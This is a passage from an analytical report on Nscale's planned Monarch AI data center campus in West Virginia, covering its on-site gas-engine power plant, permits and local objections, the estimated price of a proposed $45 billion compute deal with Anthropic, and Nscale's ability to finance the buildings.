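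The schedule looks tight. The first phase needs 864 main engines, or 288 for each of its three buildings. If Nscale took all of 2027 to equip one building, it would install 24 engines a month. It would then have to install the other 576 in the first half of 2028, at 96 a month. Nscale could spread the work evenly by equipping all three buildings at once, but it would be paying for engines at the second building before it had a tenant there. The second half of 2028 seems a more realistic date for the second building, and it could easily be later if Anthropic takes a long time to sign.

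### How electricity would reach the chips

Most data centers buy electricity from the public grid and keep generators for emergencies, but Monarch would rely entirely on its own power plant.

The gas would arrive by pipeline, but in June the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection was still reviewing permits for pipelines to the site, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026). Supplying a building with 550 MW would take roughly 110 million cubic feet of gas a day, assuming the engines turned 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. West Virginia produces a lot of gas, so Nscale should be able to find that much nearby. But it names only Nvidia and Caterpillar as its development partners at Monarch, and no gas supplier.

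Caterpillar's piston engines would then drive the generators. Each engine produces 2.5 MW and is more powerful than those on the largest towboats on that part of the Ohio, Ross reported. Seventy-two engines make up a "node", which powers one wing of a building, and each building has four nodes. The first phase doesn't depend on gas turbines, which helps because buyers of large turbines have faced waits of several years. Engines are also easier to add in small steps, and losing one removes only 2.5 MW, but Nscale will have hundreds of them to maintain.

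Each wing has its own node, so Nscale could open a building one wing at a time. This would suit the August contract, under which Anthropic accepts at least some of the capacity in blocks. The contract's four agreements may correspond to the four wings, though the matching number could be a coincidence.

Spare gas engines would be the main backup. Nscale also plans 120 engines for secondary uses such as emergency power and pumping water in a fire, and 114 of these burn diesel. Even if every diesel engine were as large as a main one and made only electricity, they would supply 285 MW, about a fifth of the phase's computing capacity. Because the spare engines also need gas, a pipeline failure would probably shut down most of the chips and could put Nscale in breach of the supply standards in the August contract.

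Between the generators and the chips, transformers change the voltage and power supplies convert alternating current to the direct current that chips use. Each conversion wastes a little energy as heat. Sudden changes in demand are a harder problem. Thousands of chips training one model can pause and restart together, so a building's demand may jump by many megawatts in under a second. A large public grid absorbs such jumps fairly easily, but piston engines cannot change their output that fast. Off-grid data centers therefore usually need batteries or similar equipment to smooth the load.

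Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. At Monarch, liquid would carry that heat away in a closed loop, which reuses the liquid instead of letting water evaporate. This saves a lot of water but usually takes more electricity, because fans and chillers have to remove the heat that evaporation would have removed.

### What the 460 MW measures

The 460 MW in both deals is probably the power for the computing equipment, not for the whole building. Nscale describes the first phase's 1.38 GW as "AI computing capacity", and a third of that is 460 MW. The engines for each building could generate 720 MW, which leaves 260 MW for cooling, electrical losses and spares.

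If the 460 MW is for computing alone, and every 100 MW of computing needs another 20 MW for cooling and losses, the building would draw 552 MW and need 221 of its 288 engines, leaving 67 in reserve. If the 460 MW is for the whole building, 184 engines would be enough, leaving 104 in reserve. A plant without a grid connection needs plenty of spares because some engines will always be under repair, but a reserve of 104 would be expensive.

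If the 460 MW had to cover cooling as well, Anthropic would get only about 383 MW of computing, a sixth less for the same rent. The contracts presumably define the figure precisely, but press reports do not, so comparisons of Monarch's price with other deals could be off by about a sixth.

### The microgrid law

A microgrid is a local power system that can run independently of the public grid. West Virginia began certifying microgrid districts under a 2022 law that allowed only two. House Bill 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey signed in April 2025, expanded the programme to attract data centers, according to The Intelligencer's *Site Certification Rules Released for West Virginia's New Data Center Microgrid Law* (2025). The limit of two no longer applies to districts where data centers use more than 70% of the electricity.

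Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Certified Microgrid Development Program*, a district can cover at most 2,250 acres, the size Nscale gives for Monarch. A power producer inside the district doesn't have to connect to a utility or get the state Public Service Commission's approval for its rates or plant, and customers cannot take complaints to the commission. The main benefit for Nscale is probably time, since a regulator's review of a 2 GW power plant could easily take a year or more.

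In return, the law bars charging ordinary utility customers for any of the cost of a district's power system. Nscale cites this as a guarantee that Monarch will not raise local electricity rates. The law strongly protects customers from the cost of engines and wires, but not from higher gas prices. If Monarch and similar projects used enough gas to push up its price, utilities that burn gas would also have higher costs.

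The law also allows no more than 10% of the campus's electricity to be sold outside the district, and only to the wholesale market. If the first building were using 550 MW and the second had no tenant, Nscale could sell only about 60 MW, although the second building's engines could produce 720 MW. Nscale therefore could not run those engines as an ordinary power station while it looked for a tenant.

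A companion law, the West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*, bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise, lighting or land use rules to a certified project, or from requiring local building permits and inspections. The State Building Code still applies, as do local property tax rates and service fees. Neither law exempts Monarch from state environmental permits.

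The state has certified Monarch as both a "high impact data center" and a microgrid. Coyne (2026) reported in *New data center project coming to Mason County, W.Va* that Morrisey announced this at a business summit around the start of September. The certification is weak evidence that Nscale can build the campus, because the West Virginia Legislature gives the commerce secretary 14 days to confirm a data center that meets the definition, which is too little time to seriously study a project this large.

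Much of the information that would help outsiders judge the schedule is confidential. Developers now applying for a microgrid district must send the state a letter with their milestones, completion date and evidence of financial capacity, but the state's *West Virginia Certified Microgrid Development Program* exempts that letter from public records requests.

### Where the permits stand

The most important permit still outstanding is probably the one for air pollution, which Nscale's subsidiary, Monarch Cloud Campus, applied for on 20 April. *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026), a column that broadly supports the project, reports that WVDEP has since found in a preliminary review that the power plant can meet air-quality requirements. But the application was still on WVDEP's open list in late November, and the department removes permits from that list once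 it has issued them (WVDEP, *NSR Permit Applications*), so Nscale probably had no final permit at that point.

Until Nscale has a permit, state rules limit what it can build. It can prepare the ground, but installing the engines, which are the source of the pollution, would be risky before approval even where the rules allowed it. A permit delay of a few months could therefore push back the whole power plant and, with it, both Anthropic buildings.

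The state will probably approve the permit. Its preliminary review was favourable, and it has already allowed another disputed power project in the same area. In November 2025 WVDEP issued an air permit for a biomass-fueled plant planned by a Fidelis affiliate, despite concerns about emissions monitoring and information the company had redacted, Mountain Media reported. Opponents could still appeal a permit for Monarch or win tighter conditions, such as better pollution controls on each engine.

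Construction has already violated the site's stormwater permit. Heavy rain on 11 July overwhelmed the barriers along the southern edge, and muddy water flowed into neighbouring homes. Inspectors also found that crews had started work in another part of the site before installing the required sediment controls. WVDEP (2026) ordered repairs and stopped work in that area until the controls were in place. The company told the department that it would pay to clean up and repair the affected homes.

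The order probably caused little delay, since it covered only part of the site and by September Bechtle was saying that everything was going well. But starting work before the sediment controls were ready suggests that crews were in a hurry, and they will have more chances to make that kind of mistake when they install hundreds of engines.

### Jobs and tax revenue

Nscale promises more than 9,400 jobs a year across West Virginia during construction and 4,220 permanent jobs once the first phase is running. In April, Shapiro said 700 people would work at the site. Most of the 4,220 jobs would therefore probably be elsewhere, at suppliers or at businesses where Monarch's staff and contractors spend money. Estimates of such indirect jobs depend heavily on the economic model used, so 700 is the safer number for Mason County.

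Nscale also expects the first phase to bring in more than $176 million a year in taxes, including $87 million for Mason County's public schools. Meadows reported that the state treasurer's office estimated about $90 million a year for the same schools, but from Monarch and a second planned data center, Tamarack, combined. Unless Tamarack would pay very little, the state expects less from Monarch than Nscale does.

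The share of the tax that stays in the county is also in dispute. Under the 2025 law, the state takes most of the property tax from data centers, according to *West Virginia's New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025), a fact sheet critical of the law from the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy. That is hard to reconcile with Nscale's estimate that the county's schools alone would get about half of the total. Local tax rates may explain the difference, since they affect each county's share, according to *Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities* (Muchow, 2026), written for the state treasury. Mason County voters renewed an extra school levy in November, which could raise the schools' share.

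### Residents' objections

Air pollution is the most serious objection. In its preliminary review, WVDEP found that Monarch's engines could emit about 619 tons of hazardous air pollutants a year, including 299 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Under federal law, a plant is a "major source" if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one such pollutant or 25 tons of all combined. Even one building's share would far exceed both thresholds.

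The Sierra Club, an environmental group, named the campus a likely major polluter in a November report, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026). Nick Preservati, director of the West Virginia Office of Energy, replied that Monarch's maximum emissions were similar to those of existing power plants and in some cases lower. Meadows objected to the group's use of potential emissions and argued that data from the running plant would be a better guide.

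Meadows is right that actual emissions will probably be lower, because such estimates usually assume that every engine runs all year. If about three-quarters ran at a time, formaldehyde would fall to about 230 tons. That would still be 23 times the federal threshold, and the state has to decide on the permit before there is any operating data. Preservati's comparison with other power plants is fair but limited, and it may not reassure people in the subdivision next door.

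The plant could also emit greenhouse gases equivalent to 11 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, according to *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, an article in the newsletter Measured AI. Nscale's promises about water, noise and electricity rates do not address these emissions.

Nscale has a good answer to the most common worry about water, which is how much the campus will use. Its closed-loop cooling uses very little water after the first filling, and the company has pledged not to cool the campus with drinking water. Closed-loop cooling would not prevent another flood like the one in July.

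Noise is harder to judge before the engines run. More than 600 might be operating at once across the three buildings. Nscale says that enclosures, mufflers, earth banks and sound walls will help keep the noise within the campus. These standard measures can work well, but if they fail, Mason County cannot enforce a noise ordinance, so residents would have to rely on the state or a lawsuit.

This loss of local control may be why the other objections are so bitter. *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked* (Schulz, 2026) reports that residents in other parts of West Virginia have complained of being left out of decisions about data centers. By late October, local governments were demanding oversight while the state continued to support new projects, according to *Data center construction continues despite local pushback* (Johnson, 2026). The legislature says it overrode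 counties to apply the same rules across the state. That is a reasonable aim for developers, who would otherwise face different rules in every county, but the legislature could have set statewide noise limits instead of only removing local ones.

WVDEP is also in an awkward position because the 2025 law lets it act to support certified projects while it decides on their permits and punishes their violations. The July order shows it is willing to stop work at Monarch, at least for a clear violation on part of the site.

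### What the second building would still need

Much of the work for the first building would also serve the second, since the two would share the land, the legal certifications and the air permit application, though the second would need its own equipment.

| Requirement | What the campus would already have | What the second building would add |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | One application for all three buildings | Nothing, if the state approves it in full |
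| Gas | A pipeline route to the site | Roughly 110 million cubic feet a day of supply, and enough pipeline capacity to carry it |
| Generation | A tested design and trained crews | 288 more engines in four nodes |
| Building and cooling | Roads, drainage and a design to copy | Its own halls, cooling loops and electrical equipment |
| Computing | Experience with the first installation | A full set of chips and network equipment |

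Decisions about the engines and the gas will probably have to come first. Nscale announced a collaboration with Caterpillar for the whole phase, but it may not have placed a firm order for all 864 engines. If it has ordered only enough for the first building, the second may have to wait behind Caterpillar's other customers. If it has ordered them all, it could equip the second building sooner but would owe money for engines with no tenant to use them. It could probably resell some of them, since they are a standard product and other data center developers need power.

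Gas is less flexible. A pipeline sized for one building would need costly work to serve two, so Nscale has to choose the pipeline's size before it knows whether Anthropic will sign. A pipeline sized for all three buildings would cost more now but make the second building much easier to deliver. It would also leave both Anthropic buildings dependent on the same pipeline, unless Nscale added another.

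## What $45 billion would buy

Anthropic and Nscale were still negotiating the proposed second deal in October, and no report gave the contract's length. Any unit price is therefore an estimate, and this one assumes six years, the length of the August contract. That seems reasonable because the talks apparently began under a right in that contract. On 29 September, Anthropic exercised a right to contract for capacity in the second building, which gave the companies 60 days to negotiate in good faith, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian account of Nscale's November prospectus. The deadline of around 28 November left them little time to design a different kind of contract.

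### The price per megawatt

Spread over six years, $45 billion is $7.5 billion a year, or about $16.3 million a year for each of the 460 megawatts. A megawatt running all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so at full use Anthropic would pay about $1.86 per kilowatt-hour of capacity.

Large industrial customers in the United States typically pay less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and fuel for Monarch should cost even less. The second building needs roughly 110 million cubic feet of gas a day. At a price of $4 per thousand cubic feet, that would come to about $160 million a year, or 2% of the rent.

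Chips are the largest cost. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* put the projected cost of the campus at $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips and the cost of its power plant. If those figures cover the three buildings of the first phase, the chips for one building would cost about $16 billion. Measured AI's estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt of computing would put that figure at $23 billion. The chips would therefore take up between a third and a half of the six years' rent, before interest on the money Nscale borrows to buy them. Doubling the price of gas would affect the economics of the deal much less than a 10% rise in the price of chips.

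### What is in a Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia sells the system planned for Monarch as a complete rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to Nvidia's product page, each rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, general-purpose processors that prepare data and run the software around the GPUs. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, or 20.7 terabytes (TB) per rack. The CPUs together have up to 54 TB of slower memory.

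A model has to fit in fast memory to answer users quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 1 TB at one byte each. One rack could hold such a model and still have plenty of room for the text of the many conversations the model is handling at once.

Nvidia's NVLink connections let the 72 GPUs work almost as one large chip. The product page lists their combined speed as 216 TB per second, but an Nvidia datasheet lists 260. If the product page is newer, Nvidia has cut the specification by 17%. Anthropic would be wise to have the contract specify a minimum performance as well as the chip's name.

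A rack can draw 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting, according to Nvidia's guide to managing power in AI data centers. Measured AI put the previous generation at 120 to 140 kilowatts. The 227 kilowatts works out to about 3.15 kilowatts for each of the rack's 72 GPUs. The GPU itself probably uses 2.3 kilowatts of that, according to an unofficial figure reported by Tom's Hardware, and the rest goes to the CPUs, network equipment and other parts.

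Estimates of the gain over the previous generation vary widely. Nvidia says on the product page that Vera Rubin can produce up to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per megawatt as its GB200 system. It also projects that training a large model would take a quarter as many GPUs. On a different model, Nvidia claimed up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300, a later version of the GB200, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. The research firm SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

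SemiAnalysis's own work produced lower figures. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt and five times its performance per dollar. The tests used engineering samples running a single model, DeepSeek R1, and the software for a new chip usually improves for a year or more after launch. About five times is the safest figure to plan with, though it may well be too low.

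Nvidia describes Vera Rubin as "now in full production" and says that manufacturers are shipping systems, but Nscale still has to obtain a very large number of the chips. One Monarch building would probably need more than five times as many Rubin GPUs as the 27,500 in a national AI data center that Nvidia is working on in Japan.

### How many chips would fit

If each GPU needs 3 kilowatts, including its share of the site's other power use, 460 MW would support about 153,000 GPUs. Anthropic would then pay about $49,000 a year for each one, or $5.60 an hour. The hourly price is $1.86 per kilowatt, so it changes in proportion to the power assumed for each GPU.

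| Power per chip | Chips in 460 MW | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kilowatts | 184,000 | $4.65 |
| 3 kilowatts | 153,000 | $5.58 |
| 3.5 kilowatts | 131,000 | $6.51 |

Nvidia's own figures cover almost exactly this range. Nvidia says a data center with Vera Rubin chips should draw about 1.1 times the power its computers use, with the extra going mainly to cooling. At the highest power setting, that comes to about 3.5 kilowatts per chip.

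The low figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU depends on MaxLPS, Nvidia's method for fitting more chips into a fixed power supply. Operators run the chips below full power, and software moves spare power to the racks that need it. With MaxLPS, Nvidia counts 400 GPUs per megawatt. Nvidia's example covers only inference, the work of answering users, and the company says testing on Vera Rubin is still in progress. Training leaves less spare power. Since Anthropic needs computing for both, 2.5 kilowatts is probably too low.

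Nscale's published totals are another check on the figure of 3 kilowatts per chip. ServerNews reports that Nscale has 461,000 chips active or under contract and 1.37 GW of capacity to run them, or 2.97 kilowatts per chip. The close match is partly luck, because the chip total includes older chips that use less power.

The increase in those totals over the summer is more useful, because most of it came from the August contract. Before that contract, Nscale had about 289,000 chips and 831 MW, according to The Next Web. It then added about 172,000 chips and 539 MW, or 3.13 kilowatts per chip. According to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026), the plan that Nscale and Microsoft announced for Monarch in March was for about 430,000 Vera Rubin chips on 1.35 GW, which is nearly the same at 3.14 kilowatts per chip.

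Both results are very close to the 3.15 kilowatts that a chip and its share of the rack use at full power, excluding cooling. This is further evidence that the 460 MW covers only the computing equipment. Measured AI's estimate that each building would draw about 600 MW at its peak also supports this. The best estimate is therefore about 147,000 chips at roughly $5.80 an hour.

If the contract is take-or-pay and Anthropic keeps the chips busy 80% of the time, each useful hour would cost about $7.25.

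How much computing Anthropic gets also depends on whether the contract prices capacity by the megawatt or by the chip. If MaxLPS works as well as Nvidia projects, a building could hold up to 40% more chips than at the highest power setting. Anthropic could get that extra computing for little or no extra rent if it pays by the megawatt. Under per-chip pricing, Nscale could charge for every chip it added, though it would also have to buy them.

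### How the price compares

Few large rentals have a public price, length and size, and none is quite like Monarch. The table uses annual averages. The price per chip-hour for Nscale's other contracts assumes that the first Monarch building holds 147,000 chips.

| Rental | Price per year | Power | Price per MW per year | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed second deal | $7.5 billion | 460 MW | $16.3 million | $5.80 |
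| Microsoft from Nscale in Norway, 2025 | $1.24 billion | About 120 MW (estimated) | $10.3 million | $2.70 |
| Nscale's contracts other than Anthropic's | $10.6 billion | 910 MW | $11.6 million | $3.90 |
| Anthropic from SpaceX, 2026 | $15 billion | 300 MW | $50 million | $7.80 |

Microsoft agreed to pay $6.2 billion over five years for capacity in Norway, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Sacra counts 52,000 GPUs there. The power figure is estimated from Nscale's Texas project, which has about 104,000 chips and 240 MW. Microsoft's much lower price per chip-hour is a little misleading because it is renting the previous generation of chips. Anthropic would pay nearly 60% more than Microsoft per megawatt but could get several times as much work from each one. Even if the GB300 chips in Norway do 50% more work than the GB200, the figures from Ibarra and colleagues imply that Monarch would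 cost less than half as much as the Norway chips for the same work.

Under the August contract, Anthropic is paying nearly 40% more per megawatt than Nscale's other customers. The Energy Mag reported that Nscale's contracts run for an average of 5.7 years and are worth about $18 billion a year in total. Without the August contract, that leaves about $10.6 billion a year for 910 MW.

Newer chips explain only part of the gap, because 194,000 of the 289,000 chips that Nscale had active or under contract before August were also Vera Rubin. Nscale may be charging more at Monarch because it has to build a power plant there, or because lenders consider Anthropic a riskier tenant than Microsoft. Market prices may also have risen since Microsoft signed in 2025. Anthropic could reasonably ask for a lower price on the second building if revenue from the first already covers shared roads, pipelines and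 engineering.

SpaceX charges far more per megawatt. The Energy Mag describes the SpaceX deal as covering all of the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has 300 MW and more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or about $7.80 per chip-hour. The unit price would be lower if those payments also cover chips at another SpaceX site. Some premium makes sense because Anthropic can use the chips now and give them up at 90 days' notice.

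### Fixing the price for six years

A customer that fixes a price for six years takes on most of the risk that the chips will lose value. If a later generation repeated the fivefold gain in performance per dollar that Ibarra and colleagues found, and buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, the rent on a Vera Rubin chip would have to fall by about 80% to compete, but Anthropic would still be paying the original price.

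Nvidia's next generation of chips may arrive before the second building opens. In 2025 Nvidia planned to ship Rubin Ultra, the successor to the first Vera Rubin systems, in the second half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025). The first Monarch building is due to open around then, and the second probably no earlier than the second half of 2028. If Anthropic paid the same $45 billion for the same chips a year later, it would get a worse deal than in August.

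The next table gives a rough idea of the stakes. It assumes that the market price of renting the same chips is $5.80 in the first year and then changes once a year. The last column shows what Anthropic would have paid to rent the same capacity one year at a time.

| Yearly change in market price | Price per chip-hour in the sixth year | Total cost at market prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% rise | $9.30 | $57.9 billion |
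| No change | $5.80 | $45 billion |
| 10% fall | $3.40 | $35.1 billion |
| 20% fall | $1.90 | $27.7 billion |

In the worst of these cases, Anthropic would overpay by more than $17 billion. Most of the loss would come late in the contract. Measured AI puts the useful life of a GPU at around four years, and Anthropic would owe $15 billion for the fifth and sixth years.

Anthropic could reduce this risk by negotiating a right to newer chips. According to Nscale's March announcement, Microsoft's letter of intent covered "future technologies" as well as Vera Rubin, and combined a multi-year computing contract with a long-term lease on the data center. That structure lets a tenant keep the building and replace the hardware. The October reports mentioned only Vera Rubin systems. Replacing them might not be easy, because Rubin Ultra racks could draw up to 600 kilowatts, more than twice as much as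 the racks planned for Monarch. Nscale might have to rebuild much of the power distribution and cooling.

The argument for fixing the price now is that computing is scarce and Anthropic loses a lot when it runs short. By Kahn's figures, the company earned nearly $7 in the first half of 2026 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. As long as demand holds up, it can pay far too much for chips and still profit from serving users. Overpaying for chips to train models is harder to justify because the income comes later, if at all.

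The SpaceX deal is also some evidence that older chips can keep their value. Anthropic agreed to pay more per hour for chips that were already running than it would pay for newer ones at Monarch. New generations don't lower the rent on old chips very much when both are scarce. But if electricity is the limit, an operator has good reason to replace old chips early, since new ones do several times as much work with the same power.

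According to ServerNews, the deal would also let Anthropic use its right to the third building within 15 working days of signing for the second, and the companies would then have another 60 days to negotiate. This right would be most valuable if rents rose and Nscale had to offer the third building at the old price. If Nscale could ask for the market price, Anthropic would have priority for the building but no protection against rising rents.

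## Whether Nscale can finance the buildings

In early December 2026, Nscale was still looking for most of the money it needs to open the Monarch buildings. The first building had a signed contract but was not yet financed, and the second had no signed contract as of mid-November. Lenders to both buildings would be relying on Nscale, a young company.

### Fast growth and large losses

Nscale gave estimates for the first nine months of 2026 in its November amendment, and EconoTimes reported them alongside the figures for a year earlier.

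| | January to September 2026 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $307.5 million | $21.3 million |
| Operating loss | $837.5 million | $67.6 million |
| Net loss | $1,691.9 million | $433.3 million |

The 2026 figures could still change, because Nscale had not closed its books for the quarter and its auditor, KPMG, had not reviewed the figures.

Nscale is trying to finance a project much larger than the rest of its business. Its revenue is growing quickly, and it took in about $167 million in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. But that rate would bring in about $670 million a year, and the August contract would pay up to eleven times as much.

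Nscale also spends more to provide its service than customers pay for it. In the first half, its direct costs were $189.6 million on revenue of $140.6 million, and Rijo notes that those costs exclude depreciation, the loss in value of its chips and buildings. Some of the shortfall may be temporary, because Nscale opened sites in Portugal and Norway during those months, and a new site needs staff and power before it is full.

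Nscale's net loss is about twice its operating loss. Interest probably explains little of the gap, because Nscale had already lost $1.02 billion by the end of June, when it owed only $137.4 million. A more likely cause is the financing that can convert into shares. When a company's shares rise in value, accounting rules often require it to record a loss on such financing, even though no cash leaves the business. The operating loss is therefore a better measure of how the business is doing, though it excludes most of Nscale's construction spending.

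Nscale's debt reached $5.5 billion at the end of September, Dina reported, up from $78.9 million at the end of 2025. It grew fortyfold in the last three months of that period. Nscale also held about $3.6 billion in cash at the end of September, so much of the borrowed money was probably still unspent.

Only about 6% of Nscale's contracts by value were active in November, so it has little rent coming in to support new loans. It also depends heavily on one customer, which supplied 52% of revenue in the first half, down from 73% in 2025. That customer was probably Microsoft, since Anthropic's building does not exist yet.

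### What the first building would cost

Nscale needs at least $30 billion more for its Anthropic project, according to Dina's account of the amendment. In September it had no binding commitments for the financing. Its cash at the end of that month would cover about 12% of the sum, even if it spent nothing on its other projects.

The $30 billion is higher than one building's share of the $71 billion estimate for the whole campus. A third of that estimate is about $24 billion, of which chips would account for $16 billion and everything else for $8 billion. The estimate comes from planning documents, according to The Next Web, and Nscale gives a similar figure of more than $69 billion on its website.

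Nscale also gave a much lower figure, "more than $20 billion", when it announced the project with Microsoft in March. Measured AI pointed out that this figure covered the campus and power plant but not the chips. The lower figure is therefore compatible with the $71 billion.

The price of chips could explain the whole gap between $24 billion and $30 billion. At Measured AI's estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt, the chips for one building would cost $23 billion instead of $16 billion. Adding $8 billion for the building and its share of the power plant gives $31 billion.

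Another possibility is that the first building's cost includes things that all three would use, such as roads, drainage and the gas pipeline. Nscale might also have included interest on the loans during construction, or a reserve for overruns. The published accounts of the filing do not break the $30 billion down, so the cause is uncertain.

If the first building costs about $30 billion because chips have become more expensive, the second will probably cost about that much too. If the $30 billion includes shared costs, the second building could cost much less, and Nscale would find it easier to finance.

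### Whether the rent would cover the loans

If Nscale borrowed the full $30 billion at 9% interest and repaid it in six equal yearly payments, each payment would be about $6.7 billion. The August contract would bring in up to about $7.4 billion a year, leaving at most about $0.7 billion for fuel, staff, repairs, insurance and any profit.

The 9% is an assumption, though a plausible one for a young company that is losing money. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, and then of combining the favourable changes. The resale case assumes that Nscale sells the chips for $3 billion at the end of the contract and uses the money to pay off the last of the loan.

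| Assumptions | Yearly loan payment | Rent left over each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale borrows $30 billion at 9% | $6.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| The interest rate is 12% | $7.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| The interest rate is 6% | $6.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Shareholders provide a quarter of the money | $5.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Nscale resells the chips for $3 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
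| 6% interest, a quarter from shareholders, and resale | $4.1 billion | $3.3 billion |

More money from shareholders makes the biggest difference. A lower interest rate helps less, because the loan is short and most of each payment goes to repaying the amount borrowed. The loan can't run for 25 or 30 years like a mortgage, because chips lose their value too quickly.

The resale price is the most uncertain of these assumptions. At $3 billion, it would be about 13% of what Nscale might pay for the chips. Old chips could sell for more than that in the early 2030s, or for almost nothing. A lender might allow more than six years to repay the part of the loan that covers the building and power plant, which should last much longer than the chips.

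Lenders usually want a project's income to exceed its loan payments by some margin. If running the building costs $0.6 billion a year, including about $160 million for gas, Nscale would have about $6.8 billion a year left to pay its lenders. If it borrowed the full $30 billion at 9%, it would have only $1.02 for every dollar due. If lenders required $1.30, which is fairly ordinary, Nscale could borrow about $23.6 billion against the rent and would need to find the other $6.4 billion elsewhere.

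Shareholders might not find this very attractive. If they put up $7.5 billion, they would earn about 12% a year before tax from the rent, after loan payments and running costs. That is only slightly more than the lenders would get, and shareholders would take much more risk. Shareholders would still own the building and the power plant after six years, though, and much of their profit would have to come from renting the building out again.

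All these figures are based on Nscale collecting full rent from the first day, but it has to borrow before it can collect any. If it owed an average of $15 billion during a year of construction, interest would add about $1.4 billion to the debt and raise the yearly payments to about $7.0 billion. If half the building then opened a year late, the first year's rent would probably not cover that year's loan payments, even if Nscale had not yet borrowed for the late chips.

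The August contract therefore pays enough to support most of the cost of the building, but not all of it on ordinary terms. Nscale needs several billion dollars from investors willing to be repaid last.

### How Nscale has borrowed for smaller projects

Nscale has raised large loans before, though none close to this size. Nscale (2026) announced in February that it had signed a $1.4 billion loan backed by its GPUs. Funds managed by the investment firms PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the loan, which was to pay for chips in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain. Nscale said lenders had offered more than it asked for.

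At the end of August, Nscale (2026) announced two more loans, of up to $1.85 billion for a site in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for one in Madison, North Carolina. All three are delayed draw term loans, which let the borrower take the money in stages as it buys equipment. This saves the borrower interest and lets lenders stop paying out if the project goes wrong. It probably also explains why Nscale owed so little at the end of June, more than four months after signing the first loan.

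Nscale set up a separate company to borrow for the Texas site. Such a company usually owns the chips and receives the rent. If it fails to pay, lenders can seize its assets but usually cannot claim the rest of Nscale's property. Nscale would probably set up a similar company for each Monarch building, so that a lender financing one building would not be exposed to losses on the other.

Rating agencies gave both August loans investment-grade ratings, meaning they considered the risk of default fairly low. This is good evidence that lenders will finance Nscale's projects on reasonable terms. But agencies rate such loans largely on the tenant's ability to pay, and the Texas tenant is probably Microsoft, one of the safest borrowers in the world. Anthropic is growing faster than Microsoft but has a much shorter record and very large commitments elsewhere.

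The two loans also covered very different shares of the cost.

| Project | Loan | Computing power | Loan per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward County, Texas | Up to $1.85 billion | About 275 MW | $6.7 million |
| Madison, North Carolina | Up to $1.2 billion | Up to 40 MW | $30 million |
| First Monarch building | At least $30 billion needed | 460 MW | $65 million |

At $50 billion per gigawatt, the chips in Texas would cost nearly $14 billion, so the loan would pay for only about 13% of them. Nscale must be getting the rest elsewhere, perhaps from the customer in advance. The North Carolina loan would cover about 60% of the cost of the chips. Nscale is renting space in an existing building there, so it does not have to build a power plant.

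If Nscale borrowed as much per megawatt at Monarch as in North Carolina, it would raise $13.8 billion, less than half of what it needs. On the Texas terms, it would raise about $3 billion. The three loans total $4.45 billion, about 15% of the money needed for the first Monarch building.

Payment in advance could help Nscale a lot, because it works like an interest-free loan from the tenant. In *What the Price Believes* (2026), an analysis of Nscale's S-1, Cape Fear Advisors counted $19.2 billion that customers had yet to pay. It is unclear how much of that, if any, Anthropic would pay before its building opens. The reported conditions on delivery and acceptance suggest that Anthropic would make most of its payments later.

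### The September financing and the delayed IPO

The money Nscale raised in September is closer to what the first building needs, because investors can accept shares instead of repayment. The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported that the company was negotiating for up to $3.5 billion, including $1.5 billion of convertible notes led by investment firm Third Point and about $2 billion from Nvidia. Nscale agreed on more than $3 billion later that month.

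Nscale disclosed $1 billion from Nvidia in its first public filing, according to Dina, and $2 billion in the November amendment. The increase probably comes from a separate $1 billion sale of convertible notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia, which EconoTimes reported was due to close around 16 November.

The convertible notes sold to Nvidia are unsecured, so banks with a claim on particular chips would be repaid before Nvidia if Nscale failed. A bank might therefore treat the money from the notes almost like shareholders' money. But Nscale has other uses for that money, including 11 projects besides Monarch. According to Forkast, it also agreed in July to pay $1.65 billion for Anyscale, which makes software for assigning work to chips. Paying even part of that in cash would leave noticeably less for construction.

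Nscale had hoped to raise more money by selling shares to the public. In August, *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026) reported that the IPO could come as soon as September. By 10 November, Nscale was considering a delay until 2027, according to a Telegraph report cited in *Nscale prüft eine Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (Dobler, 2026).

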